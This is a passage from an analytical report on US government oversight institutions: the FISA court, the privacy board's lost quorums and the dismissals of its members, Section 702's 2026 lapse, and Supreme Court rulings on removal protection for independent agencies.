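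The FBI has had similar problems. In August 2024, Justice Department officials learned that an FBI filtering tool allowed searches for Americans that nobody counted or tracked, according to the Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on surveillance. The court described this in a March 2025 opinion, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published a redacted copy six months later (ODNI, 2025). The FBI switched the tool off (Nextgov, *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse*, 2026). But in March 2026 a judge again objected to agencies' tools for processing messages, according to The American Prospect (2026).

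In most of these cases, the judges forced a change once they knew the facts. The agencies eventually admitted the violations, perhaps because a government lawyer who misleads a judge risks their career. But nobody knows how many violations went unnoticed or unreported, and judges can't stop a violation they learn about three years later.

### The Carter Page applications

The FBI's surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, showed that the court could also be misled about a single person. The FBI was investigating possible links between the campaign and Russia. Between October 2016 and June 2017, it obtained four successive orders against Page, each from a different judge.

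In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications, seven in the first and ten more in the renewals. The FBI had relied partly on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British spy whose research Democrats had paid for. When Steele's main source contradicted parts of those reports in January 2017, the FBI didn't tell the court. It also left out that Page had been an approved CIA contact and had told the agency about some of his meetings with Russians. An FBI lawyer altered an email to say that Page had not been a CIA source, and later pleaded guilty.

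Horowitz found no documents or testimony showing that political bias had caused the FBI to seek the orders. The Justice Department later conceded that at least the last two lacked a sufficient basis.

Horowitz then checked a sample of 29 other applications, made between 2014 and 2019. The FBI is supposed to keep a file with a document supporting each factual statement in an application. It couldn't produce the file for four of the 29. The other 25 all contained apparent errors or unsupported statements, averaging about 20 each. Many were trivial, such as a wrong date, and the department later judged only a few important.

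In 2000 the government confessed to errors in about 75 applications in terrorism cases, and the FBI responded the next year by introducing the files as a check. By the time of Horowitz's audit, the check was not working properly. This is a clear example of oversight fading after a problem, but it happened inside the FBI, where the court couldn't see it. The judges could not have found the missing facts about Page by reading the applications more carefully, because those facts were in the government's own files.

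After the report became public, the court's presiding judge rebuked the FBI and ordered it to propose reforms. The court then appointed David Kris, a former Justice Department official, to assess the proposals, and barred officials under investigation over the Page case from working on applications.

### Is the court a rubber stamp?

The Record reports that some policymakers, particularly House Republicans, call the court a "rubber stamp". The traditional figures seem to support that description. From 1979 to 2012 the court approved almost 34,000 applications and refused about a dozen. In 2015 it received 1,457 requests and refused none, according to a Reuters report cited in IVN's *FISA Court Rejected Zero Surveillance Requests from NSA, FBI in 2015* (2016).

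Walton replied that these figures counted only final applications and left out requests that the government had changed or abandoned after hearing that a judge was unlikely to approve them. When the court began keeping track, it found that 24.4% of the matters submitted from July to September 2013 had involved substantive changes because of its questions or decisions. Walton admitted that whether a change was substantive, and whether the court had caused it, could be "a judgment call".

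He also pointed out that ordinary courts refuse even fewer wiretaps. From 2008 to 2012, judges turned down five of 13,593 applications in criminal cases. This shows that a low refusal rate is normal for warrants, but judges may review a criminal wiretap again if the defence challenges it at trial.

Since 2015, the law has required the courts' administrative office to publish its own count. That count includes drafts the government dropped after learning that the judge would not approve them as proposed.

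| Year | Applications | Approved as proposed | Modified | Refused in part | Refused in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,752 | 1,378 | 339 | 26 | 9 |
| 2017 | 1,614 | 1,147 | 391 | 50 | 26 |
| 2018 | 1,318 | 985 | 261 | 42 | 30 |
| 2024 | 308 | 228 | 64 | 15 | 0 |
| 2025 | 257 | 157 | 82 | 15 | 3 |

The last two rows cover only wiretaps and physical searches, which make up most of the court's individual cases. One application from 2024 was still pending at the end of that year. The court changed or refused 21% to 29% of applications in 2016–18, 26% in 2024 and 39% in 2025. These figures don't suggest that its scrutiny has weakened. The unusually high figure for 2025 doesn't establish a trend toward stricter scrutiny either, because it covers only one year and there were so few applications.

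The counting method matters a great deal. For 2025, the Justice Department also reported its own count of final applications. The court approved all 250 that included electronic surveillance, modifying only eight.

The high rate of changes shows that the court doesn't approve whatever it receives, but it doesn't prove that the court's decisions are right. Suppose the government drafts 100 applications, ten of which are too weak. A strict court might make the government strengthen or withdraw all ten, then approve everything left. A lax court would approve all 100. Both would report approving every final application. A count that included changes and withdrawals would show the strict court's work, but not whether ten was the right number to challenge. Modifications also include shorter surveillance periods and new reporting duties, some of which may make little difference to the target.

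Every decision also counts equally in the figures. One of the applications to surveil Page counts as much as any other application, and a Section 702 certification counts once, even though it can cover a vast number of targets. Some information-gathering never reaches the court. In 2025 the FBI made about 29,000 requests for records through national security letters, which don't need a judge's approval.

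The court's lawyers speak to Justice Department lawyers daily and sometimes meet them two or three times a week. Texas Public Radio (2013) said this could leave the court open to the charge of operating "hand in glove" with them. Until 2009 the court's offices were in the department's headquarters. Such closeness could produce what Wilmarth calls cognitive capture, but the lawyers' conversations are also how the court's staff find weak applications. The rebukes from Walton and Bates are evidence against general capture, although the court's long acceptance of bulk telephone collection shows the danger of hearing no opposing argument.

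### Outside advocates

Congress tried to supply the missing argument in the USA Freedom Act of 2015, the law that ended bulk collection of telephone records. The act created a panel of at least five outside experts with security clearances, who can serve as *amici curiae*, or "friends of the court". The court must appoint one when a case involves a new or significant interpretation of the law, unless it finds that inappropriate, and it may appoint one in any other case. Twelve people had joined the panel by 2023, according to EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)*. The act also requires the government to review the court's significant opinions and publish as much of them as possible, or at least a summary.

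The courts still rarely appoint amici. They made four appointments in 2015, according to emptywheel's *In 2017 the Government Withdrew Three FISA Collection Requests* (2018), and seven in 2024. These figures overstate the number of cases with an amicus, because two amici in one case count as two appointments. Most applications raise no new legal question, so a low number isn't necessarily a problem. But *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts* (2021), which examined the first five years, called the record "mixed at best". It found that the court had appointed no amicus in several cases that seemed to raise obviously new or significant questions.

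Amici can have an effect without appearing. According to emptywheel, the government gave up three requests in 2017 after the court raised the possibility of appointing an amicus. The official category also includes requests that the government altered to avoid the new legal question, so it may have changed some of the three rather than dropped them. Either way, the prospect of an opponent seems to have changed its behaviour.

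But an amicus can't help much with a case like Page's. Chin notes in the *Yale Law Journal* that the case raised new concerns about the court's one-sided hearings. The court had no duty to appoint an amicus, because the applications mainly raised questions of fact rather than a new point of law. A good one might have asked harder questions about Steele, but would not normally have seen the FBI's underlying files. In 2020 the Senate voted 77–19 to make the court use amici more often, including in cases involving political campaigns. The Senate added this to a surveillance bill the House had already passed, but the House never approved the amended version.

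Some evidence also suggests that judges can hear an opposing argument in secret and still side with the government. In 2015 Amy Jeffress, one of the first amici, told the court that the FBI's searches of Section 702 data for Americans had too few safeguards, but the judge disagreed. Nearly a decade later, in the Hasbajrami case, an ordinary federal judge in New York held that the FBI should have obtained a warrant before searching the data for a Brooklyn man's messages, though she still let prosecutors use the evidence. One trial judge's decision doesn't settle the question, but it shows that the surveillance court's view of the law was open to serious dispute.

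### The 2024 law and the 2026 lapse

Section 702 has an expiry date, so Congress has to reconsider it every few years. Roberta Romano recommended expiry dates for crisis laws, although this one applies to the government's surveillance power, and the court would continue if that power lapsed. The deadline gives critics some leverage. In 2023 the government published a court opinion that described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches of Section 702 data, and at the next renewal Congress fought over whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the data for information about Americans. In April 2024 a House amendment to require one failed on a 212–212 tie.

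The law that passed that month renewed Section 702 for two years. It required more kinds of companies to cooperate, but it also made FBI agents get approval and record their reasons before searching for Americans, and made the Justice Department audit the searches. In response to the Page case, the law restricted the use of political research and press reports in applications. It also told the court to appoint an amicus for each annual Section 702 review, unless this would be inappropriate or cause undue delay. The Administrative Office reports that the court never used these exceptions in 2024. The amicus requirement improved the court's procedure, but the FBI's filtering tool came to light within four months of the law's passage, showing that the new records of searches had been incomplete from the start.

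The next deadline was 20 April 2026. House leaders failed to pass either a five-year renewal or the 18-month one that President Trump wanted, and Congress extended the law only to 30 April, according to Michigan Public (2026). On 29 April the House voted 235–191 for a three-year renewal with tougher criminal penalties for abuse (ABC News, *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate*, 2026). The Senate declined to take it up. Congress instead passed another short extension on 30 April, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

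Many Democrats then turned against renewal after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing-finance official and political loyalist, to lead the intelligence director's office temporarily. A Senate vote failed on 5 June when seven Republicans joined the Democrats (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). The House rejected a short extension on 11 June (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026), and the law expired the next day. Trump then said he would not support renewal unless Congress also passed his voting bill, the Save America Act (Viviani, *Trump won’t back FISA renewal unless Save America Act passed too*, 2026).

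Congress was debating without an important piece of evidence, the court's opinion of 17 March 2026. The opinion described serious abuses that affected Americans' rights, according to Wyden (2026), a letter from Senator Ron Wyden to other senators. The leaders of the Senate intelligence committee had asked the administration to publish the opinion by 15 May, but it was still secret on 3 June, so Wyden could only urge senators to read a classified summary. The 2015 law requires the government to release important opinions but sets no firm deadline.

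The surveillance continued after the law expired because the court had approved another year of collection on 17 March, and the law lets an existing approval run its full term. Companies must therefore keep handing over messages until 17 March 2027. The court's approval was meant to limit the programme, but it now keeps the programme running. The court's powers over individual wiretaps are unaffected, and Congress made no permanent change to its role in 2026.

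Congress had not renewed Section 702 by 20 November, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, wanted to renew it before the new Congress arrived in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Wyden opposed any renewal without major reforms and thought he had never been so close to winning them. If Congress passes nothing by March, the court will have no law under which to approve another year of surveillance.

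## What happened to the US privacy board?

The surveillance court seldom hears an opposing argument, and members of the intelligence committees can't publicly explain what they have learned in secret. The privacy board (PCLOB) can help with both problems. Its members may read classified files, and the law requires them to publish as much of their findings as secrecy allows. But the board needs at least three of its five members to do most of this work. Between January 2008 and April 2026, it had fewer than three for about eight years in total.

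### From the White House to independence

Congress created the board in 2004 on the advice of the 9/11 Commission, but in a weak form. The Congressional Research Service's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* describes an earlier Senate bill that would have required the Senate to confirm all five members and given them six-year terms. The final law put the board inside the president's office and let the president dismiss its members at will. In 2007 White House officials made more than 200 changes to the board's first report, and Lanny Davis, its only Democrat, resigned.

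Congress rebuilt the board that August as an independent agency. Every member now needed Senate confirmation and served a six-year term, and no more than three could come from one party. Eleven members of Congress explained in the Brennan Center's *Brief of Members of Congress as Amici Curiae* (2025) that White House influence had kept the old board from doing its job. The new law dropped the language allowing the president to dismiss members at will, but it didn't require the president to have a good reason. This omission became important eighteen years later.

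The independent board then had no members for more than four years. The old members' terms ended in January 2008, and the Senate didn't confirm any new ones until August 2012, when it approved four. The Intercept blames a lack of cooperation between the parties under both Bush and Obama. The party-balance rule may have made the delay worse, since it required at least two members from outside the president's party. The fifth member, David Medine, became the full-time chair in May 2013, shortly before Edward Snowden's disclosures.

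### What the board found in 2014

In January 2014 the board reported on the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records. Three of the five members concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the collection and that the government should end it. The two Republican members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins, thought the programme was legal. The board found no case in which the records had made a real difference to an investigation of a terrorist threat to the United States. In seven years they had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, whom the FBI might have found without them.

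Congress ended the programme in 2015 and created the surveillance court's panel of outside advocates, which resembled another of the board's proposals. The eleven members of Congress call the report "instrumental", although they wrote this while defending the board in court. But a review group chosen by President Obama had already recommended that the government stop holding the records, and an appeals court ruled against the programme weeks before Congress voted. The board probably contributed most by checking the claim that the records stopped attacks. Journalists and most members of Congress couldn't check it because they couldn't see the classified case files.

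The same five members judged Section 702 much more favourably in July 2014. They gave the public its first full description of how the programme worked and concluded that its core was lawful and valuable. They also agreed that it would be a "relatively poor vehicle to repress domestic dissent", because the law doesn't let agencies use it to monitor any American comprehensively. But they thought some parts came close to the constitutional limit, including the searches for information about Americans. The agencies accepted most of the board's ten recommendations. For example, NSA and CIA analysts had to start writing down why a search for an American was likely to produce foreign intelligence.

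Within six months, the board condemned one programme and largely endorsed another, so it was hard to dismiss as biased for or against the agencies.

### What the board can't do without a quorum

Despite its success, the board soon lost powers and members. By early 2016 Congress had barred it from reviewing covert programmes and removed its role in overseeing a new cybersecurity law, according to emptywheel's *With Upcoming David Medine Departure, Will PCLOB Slip Back into Meaninglessness?* Medine left that July and nobody replaced him. Two more members left in January 2017, and by the end of February only Collins remained.

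The board needs a quorum of three members to make official decisions. The current rules for operating "sub-quorum", with fewer than three, are in PCLOB's *Sub-Quorum Authorities and Operations When the Position of Chair is Vacant* (2024), which the board adopted two weeks before that year's presidential election.

| Task | With one or two members | With no members |
|---|---|---|
| Start a new investigation | Not allowed | Not allowed |
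| Continue an investigation that a quorum approved | Staff may request documents, hold interviews and receive briefings | Staff may still gather information |
| Publish findings | Only as a staff report, and only if every remaining member agrees | Not allowed |
| Advise the government | Members may give their own advice, but not the board's | Not allowed |
| Ask the Attorney General for a subpoena | Not allowed | Not allowed |
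| Brief Congress | Allowed | Staff may describe past and current work |

A staff report must also make clear that no quorum voted on it. If an agency is slow to cooperate, the staff can't make a formal request to its head, so the board's top lawyer has to raise the matter with the agency's lawyers.

The ban on new investigations matters more the longer it lasts. A board that loses its quorum for three months may barely be affected, because the staff have plenty of approved projects to finish. After several years they will run out of projects, even if Congress funds the board well. The board also can't respond to a new scandal unless an existing project happens to cover it.

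The board has lost its quorum three times since it began work.

| Sub-quorum period | How it began | Fewest members |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 to October 2018 | Members left and nobody replaced them | One |
| Mid-2021 to February 2022 | Members left and nobody replaced them | Two |
| January 2025 onwards (one member in April 2026) | The White House dismissed members | One |

The first period came at a bad time. The board missed its end-of-2016 target for publishing a report on surveillance under Executive Order 12333, which covers much of what American agencies do abroad. American officials had also assured Europeans that the board would help oversee Privacy Shield, an agreement on transferring personal data to the United States. In January 2018 Congress renewed Section 702 without new advice from the board, though Collins could testify on her own behalf.

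In early 2017 the board had about eight staff. POGO's *Key Government Privacy Watchdog Muzzled During Surveillance Debate* explains that it couldn't hire more because it had no chair, and only a chair could hire. The law has since changed to let the remaining members hire staff by unanimous agreement, even if only one member is left.

Later budgets suggest that Congress had not given up on the board. PCLOB's *Congressional Budget Justifications* show that it had $12.3 million for the 2023 fiscal year, including $1.7 million carried over, and asked for $14.4 million for 2024, partly to hire more people. But a board without a quorum could not open a new investigation, whatever its budget.

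### A divided report in 2023

The board regained its quorum in February 2022 and published a second report on Section 702 in September 2023. All five members thought the programme was valuable and wanted Congress to renew it, but they split along party lines over searches of its data for information about Americans. The three Democrats described serious FBI violations and wanted the surveillance court to approve each of these searches, except in cases such as emergencies. The two Republicans, Beth Williams and Richard DiZinno, thought this would make the programme much less useful.

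Congress rejected a warrant requirement the following April, when the House vote tied. Eleven members of Congress say that Congress has enacted many of the board's other suggestions over the years. The main effect of the board's report in 2024 was probably to give both sides of the debate better facts. The board's members disagreed about the central question, so the board could hardly have settled it for Congress.

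### The dismissals of January 2025

On 21 January 2025, the day after President Trump's second inauguration, the White House told the board's Democrats to resign within two days or lose their jobs. The board had four members, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). The Record reports that the board's chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, was already planning to leave. Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc, whom Trump had nominated in 2018, refused to resign, and the White House dismissed them. Williams, the only Republican, kept her seat.

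Without the dismissals, Felten, LeBlanc and Williams would have given the board exactly the three members it needed for a quorum. Dismissing either Felten or LeBlanc would have been enough to stop it from acting.

Felten and LeBlanc sued in February, alleging that they were dismissed solely to deny the board a quorum and keep Congress and the public from learning how the administration treated privacy. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* documents the case. Judge Reggie Walton, who had rebuked the NSA in 2009 as a member of the surveillance court, heard it. On 21 May he ruled that Congress had made the board independent, which implied that a president could dismiss its members only for good cause. He ordered the board to treat the two men as if they had never left. The ruling restored the quorum, at least on paper,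 for almost six weeks.

On 1 July a panel of three appeals judges put Walton's order on hold. They reasoned in the D.C. Circuit's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025) that Congress must use very clear language to limit a president's power to dismiss officials, and that the board's statute contains no such language. The judges accepted that courts have occasionally inferred a limit, but only for bodies that decide cases like a court. The board only analyses government actions and gives advice. On this reasoning, its members were easier to dismiss because it had no power over anyone.

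Felten and LeBlanc had also argued that the board couldn't carry out its legal duties without them. The judges were not persuaded, because the Supreme Court had recently sided with the government in a similar dispute despite hearing the same objection.

The panel's order was temporary, but the appeal has moved slowly. Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025) reports that the appeals court postponed its hearing until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. The justices have since ruled that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*. The appeal was apparently still undecided in mid-November 2026, when James urged the court to side with the dismissed members in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties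 Watchdog* (2026).

Even a complete victory for Felten and LeBlanc would no longer be enough alone to restore the quorum. Felten's term ended in January 2025, and under Walton's order he could have stayed for one more year at most. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028. If he rejoined Williams, the board would have two members, and only the president can nominate the third it needs. The government has therefore gained from the delay much of what it would have gained by winning.

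### The 2026 report

In December 2024, while it still had a quorum, the board approved an update to its 2023 report. The staff published the update, PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), on 2 April 2026, eighteen days before the law was due to expire. Williams was the only member who could approve its release.

The staff concluded that Section 702 remained one of the country's most valuable intelligence tools and that Congress's 2024 reforms seemed to be working. FBI searches for Americans had fallen 87%, from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025. Government reviews found that 98.5% of the searches made between April and November 2024 had followed the rules.

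The 2023 majority had worried mainly that the FBI searched for Americans too often and too carelessly. In the 2026 report, the staff also warned that the FBI could miss threats by searching too little. They had learned that some agents might be avoiding searches because of the paperwork, repeated audits and fear of punishment for mistakes. The staff didn't repeat the majority's call for court approval among their main findings, but their report covered only what had changed since the 2023 report, which had assessed the whole programme.

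Some of this good news has independent support. The surveillance court and the Justice Department's inspector general both concluded in 2025 that the FBI's searches had improved. But the staff admitted that two years of data was too little to judge the reforms fully.

Other evidence is less reassuring. Almost all of the fall in searches had happened by 2024, and the number then rose by about a third in 2025, from 5,518 to 7,413. Searches involving politicians, journalists, religious groups and other sensitive subjects rose from 227 to 839. The staff thought the FBI's filtering tool had probably posed little risk to privacy, because its results mostly overlapped with those of earlier FBI searches. But nobody had counted the tool's searches, so a compliance rate can't cover them.

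The report also assesses only the procedures that the surveillance court approved in 2025. Two weeks before the staff published the report, the court issued the opinion that Senator Ron Wyden says described serious abuses. That opinion was still secret in late November, according to *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026).

### Can one member be independent?

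Critics objected to the report's authorship as well as its content. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* quotes Kia Hamadanchy of the American Civil Liberties Union, who called it the product of "a single member hostile to civil liberties concerns". Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology nicknamed it a "BethCLOB report". Wyden pointed out that Williams was a former Trump appointee and accused her of asking for more warrantless spying on Americans. His accusation goes further than the report's text, which warns only against failing to make searches "where appropriate".

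Williams had defended the board's position in a February 2025 speech, according to Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers*. She insisted that the board was "open for business" and that its independent oversight would continue. She pointed to the previous period without a quorum, when the staff had produced recommendations about the CIA's activities. She believed the board was better prepared this time, though she accepted that it couldn't do everything it had done before. After the 2026 report, a spokesperson added that the staff had followed rules adopted by a board with a quorum. Three of that board's four members were Democrats, so it would be unfair to accuse Williams of inventing the procedure.

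The agencies also kept cooperating, and the board did much more than it could have with no members. The staff received briefings from the FBI, CIA, NSA and others, persuaded the government to declassify some information, and sent Congress a longer classified version. In September 2025 the board had released a review of the privacy safeguards that President Biden ordered for intelligence-gathering in 2022.

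There is no sign that anyone told Williams what to conclude. The report broadly matches the views she expressed in 2023, when she was free to disagree with the majority and did. But in 2023 readers could compare her argument with that of three colleagues who had seen the same classified files. By 2026 the White House had removed the people most likely to object, and Williams was the only member left, so her approval alone met the requirement that every remaining member agree.

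It is harder to know what would have happened if the staff had written a damning report. Williams could have blocked it, and the president can dismiss her too as long as the appeals court's order stands. Readers can't tell from the published report whether either possibility made the staff more cautious.

### How empty seats stop a board

Congress would have to vote to abolish the board or cut its budget, and the board's supporters could contest that vote. A president can stop most of the board's work by not nominating members, and the Senate can do the same by not voting on nominees. Neither has to defend the inaction at a particular moment, and it can be hard to tell hostility from ordinary delay.

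Empty seats on the board can therefore have different causes. The first two periods without a quorum look largely like neglect, as Downs's theory of falling attention would predict. In 2017 the board had been shrinking for months before Trump took office, and the Senate eventually filled the seats. In 2025 the White House acted on Trump's first full day in office and dismissed two members who wanted to stay. Falling attention can't explain that, although it may explain why the dismissals did the White House so little political damage.

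Lewis found that agencies with party-balance rules lasted longer than others, and the privacy board has survived. But it has often been unable to do its main job when Congress most needed its advice. Section 702 has come up for renewal four times. In 2012 the board had just gained its first members and had no chair. In 2018 and 2026 it had one member. 2024 was the only time Congress had a recent report that a working board had debated and voted on.

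If Williams leaves before the Senate confirms anyone else, the staff will no longer be able to publish reports. An acting director could still pay salaries, sign contracts and evaluate employees.

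## Do protected posts, secure funding and allies keep an overseer strong?

The privacy board had a party-balance rule and fixed terms for its members, but the White House could still dismiss them. Lewis found that such protections help agencies survive, but an agency can survive without being able to do its job. Recent cases involving American regulators, auditors and consumer watchdogs, and one British committee, show how opponents get around these protections and what has sometimes stopped them.

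### Fixed terms, party balance and for-cause protection

Fixed terms help most when members' terms end at different times. The Federal Reserve Board has seven governors with staggered 14-year terms, so if everyone serves in full, one seat opens every two years. A president can then fill two seats in one four-year term, and needs a second term to choose a majority.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, has the same party-balance rule as the privacy board. No more than three of its five commissioners can belong to one party, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). The minority members see the same files as the majority and can disagree in public. But the rule doesn't require a president to fill the other two seats.

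For-cause protection means that a president can dismiss an official only for stated reasons. For FTC commissioners, the law lists inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance. The other two rules, on seven-year terms and party balance, are weak without this protection, because a president could end terms early and immediately create a one-party commission by dismissing the minority members.

In 1935 the Supreme Court upheld the FTC's for-cause protection in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. It reasoned that the commission worked more like a legislature or a court than like part of the president's administration. Congress relied on that decision for ninety years and gave dozens of agencies similar protection.

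### *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but didn't accuse them of neglect or misconduct. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which had to follow *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her, six to three, and overruled that decision.

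Chief Justice John Roberts based the majority opinion in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) largely on accountability. He argued that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who needs other officials to exercise part of it on the president's behalf. Voters can fairly punish a president for bad decisions only if the president controls the officials who make them. If commissioners can ignore the president, voters have nobody to blame. Roberts also denied that protecting commissioners from being fired takes politics out of an agency, arguing that an agency free of the president usually becomes more obedient to Congress.

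This reasoning applied easily to the FTC because the agency makes binding rules, decides cases against companies, and sues for penalties that can reach billions of dollars.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who wrote the dissent, argued that the Constitution has no provision specifically about removing officials and that its drafters never debated the subject at their convention (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). Later judges and commentators disagreed about it. Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887, and she thought the Court should not upset such a long practice when the history was so unclear. She also complained that the majority had left basic questions unanswered and predicted that "chaos will follow" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

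Roberts's argument is strongest for a regulator that can fine private companies, and weaker for a body that checks the president's own subordinates. Voters can blame a president for illegal surveillance only if they find out about it, and a president who can fire the people who would tell them can influence whether they do. Slaughter's case didn't raise this problem, because the FTC mostly oversees businesses.

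The ruling also left the commission's powers in place. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, asked whether Congress would have given independent agencies so much power if it had known that presidents would control them. Congress could take the power back, but a president would probably veto the bill, so Congress might need a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

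The justices reached a different result for the Federal Reserve on the same day. In August 2025, Trump tried to dismiss one of its governors, Lisa Cook, whose term runs until 2038. He cited an allegation that she had committed mortgage fraud before joining the board. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five of the nine justices let her keep her post while her lawsuit continues.

Roberts, who wrote this opinion too, held that the law entitled Cook to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond, and a deadline for doing so. He also held that the reason for a dismissal must be substantial, which depends partly on how serious the misconduct was and whether it related to the governor's work. Otherwise a president could use almost any past mistake as a pretext, and governors would have that in mind whenever they voted.

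Roberts explained the Federal Reserve's special treatment by its history. He considered it the successor to two early national banks that the president didn't control. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings. Sotomayor had asked in the other case why only agencies that influence monetary policy should escape the rule. A test based on the 1790s also does little for newer kinds of oversight, such as wiretap supervision and software testing, which didn't exist then.

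Cook's case is the best recent example of for-cause protection working, although the lower courts could still decide that Trump had sufficient cause. But the Federal Reserve had the advantage of being more important to the economy than most overseers. Justice Brett Kavanaugh warned that even temporary doubt about its independence could cause turmoil in the American and world economies, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The privacy board's loss of its quorum, by contrast, had little effect on markets.

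### Who may still have protection?

The two rulings leave different American officials in very different positions.

| Officials | Position after June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Federal Reserve governors | Protected, but a president can dismiss them for a substantial cause after hearing their side |
| Members of commissions that make rules, decide cases or sue | The president can probably dismiss them at will |
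| Judges of the surveillance court | Unaffected, because they are federal judges with life tenure |
| Judges of specialist courts such as the Tax Court | The Supreme Court left the question open |
| Heads of bodies that assist Congress | Probably still protected from the president |

The last row matters most for oversight. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help it with its own functions. He also cited an earlier decision that distinguished the power to investigate and inform from the power to sue. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, fits this description well. Its head serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can begin the process of removing them.

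The limits of the president's power to dismiss officials are still unclear. Trump also tried to dismiss Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, who works in the Library of Congress. The Supreme Court let her stay in office during her lawsuit but said it was not ruling on the merits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

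The privacy board only investigates and advises, so it might seem to qualify too. But the appeals judges in its members' case counted its lack of power against them, along with the lack of any stated protection in its statute. So a body with little power may have the best constitutional case for protection but still not get it unless Congress writes it clearly into the law.

The Congressional Research Service suggests other ways for Congress to restrain a president who controls a commission. Congress could require a quorum, or more than a simple majority for each decision, so that the commission can't act without a member of the other party. These rules could work for a regulator, because a president usually needs the regulator to act, but they could easily backfire for an oversight body, as the quorum rule did for the privacy board.

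### The dismissed inspectors general

Congress put inspectors general inside government departments after the Watergate scandal. A president can dismiss them without cause. The law requires only 30 days' notice to Congress and detailed reasons for each dismissal. According to The Washington Times (2025), Congress adopted the current version of this rule in 2022 in response to Trump's dismissal of two inspectors general in 2020.

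On 24 January 2025, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, including those at all but two cabinet departments (AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general*). Each received the same two-sentence email, which mentioned "changing priorities". Trump did not give Congress the required notice or reasons.

Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* records that in September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found Trump had almost undoubtedly broken the law. She still refused to reinstate them, because he could send Congress the required notice and lawfully remove them 30 days later. By then he had nominated replacements at five of the agencies, and the Senate had confirmed one, CBS News reports. Reyes put the rest of the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided Slaughter's case. In July 2026 she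 told both sides to prepare for the next stage, in which the dismissed officials could still seek remedies such as back pay.

Trump skipped a required procedure with both Cook and the inspectors general, but only Cook kept her job. Even if he gives Cook a hearing, he will still need a good enough reason to dismiss her, whereas he could have dismissed the inspectors general after giving Congress 30 days' notice, whatever Congress thought of his reasons. The notice rule gives Congress time to object, which is useful only when Congress wants to object and can make the president listen.

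### What happens to the money if nobody acts

Most American agencies depend on annual appropriations, which Congress votes on each year. The vote keeps an agency answerable to elected politicians, but it also lets opponents win by blocking the money, without repealing the law that created the agency. An agency with independent income keeps receiving money unless someone changes the rules.

| Source of money | Example | How an opponent can cut it |
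|---|---|---|
| Annual vote of the legislature | Office of Technology Assessment | Leave it out of one year's budget |
| Budget of the department under review | UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee | Refuse an increase while the work grows |
| Industry fees, with another agency approving the budget | The audit board | Approve a smaller budget |
| Payments from the central bank | The consumer bureau | Lower the legal cap, or get the bureau's head to stop asking |

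James and colleagues found that British executive agencies that relied less on Parliament for money were less likely to be abolished. But this doesn't show that these agencies kept working well, and the consumer bureau shows how an agency can survive without doing so.

### The consumer bureau's independent income

The consumer bureau protects people who borrow money or use banks. Its director decides how much money it needs, up to a legal cap, and the Federal Reserve pays. The Economic Policy Institute notes that the Supreme Court ruled this arrangement constitutional in 2024.

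The arrangement protected the bureau fairly well from hostile politicians in Congress. They could not cut off its money by leaving it out of the annual budget, so they had to change the law. In July 2025 they did, almost halving the cap on its funding, but the bureau still had an income.

It worked much less well against the bureau's own leadership. Congress had barred presidents from firing the director without cause, but the Supreme Court struck that protection down in 2020. Any new president could then put an opponent of the bureau in charge, and Trump did so in February 2025. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) reports that over the next six months the bureau ordered staff to stop work, closed examinations of companies, and ended contracts, jobs and enforcement cases. The administration also tried to dismiss up to 90% of the staff, according to Reuters' *US appeals court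 blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026).

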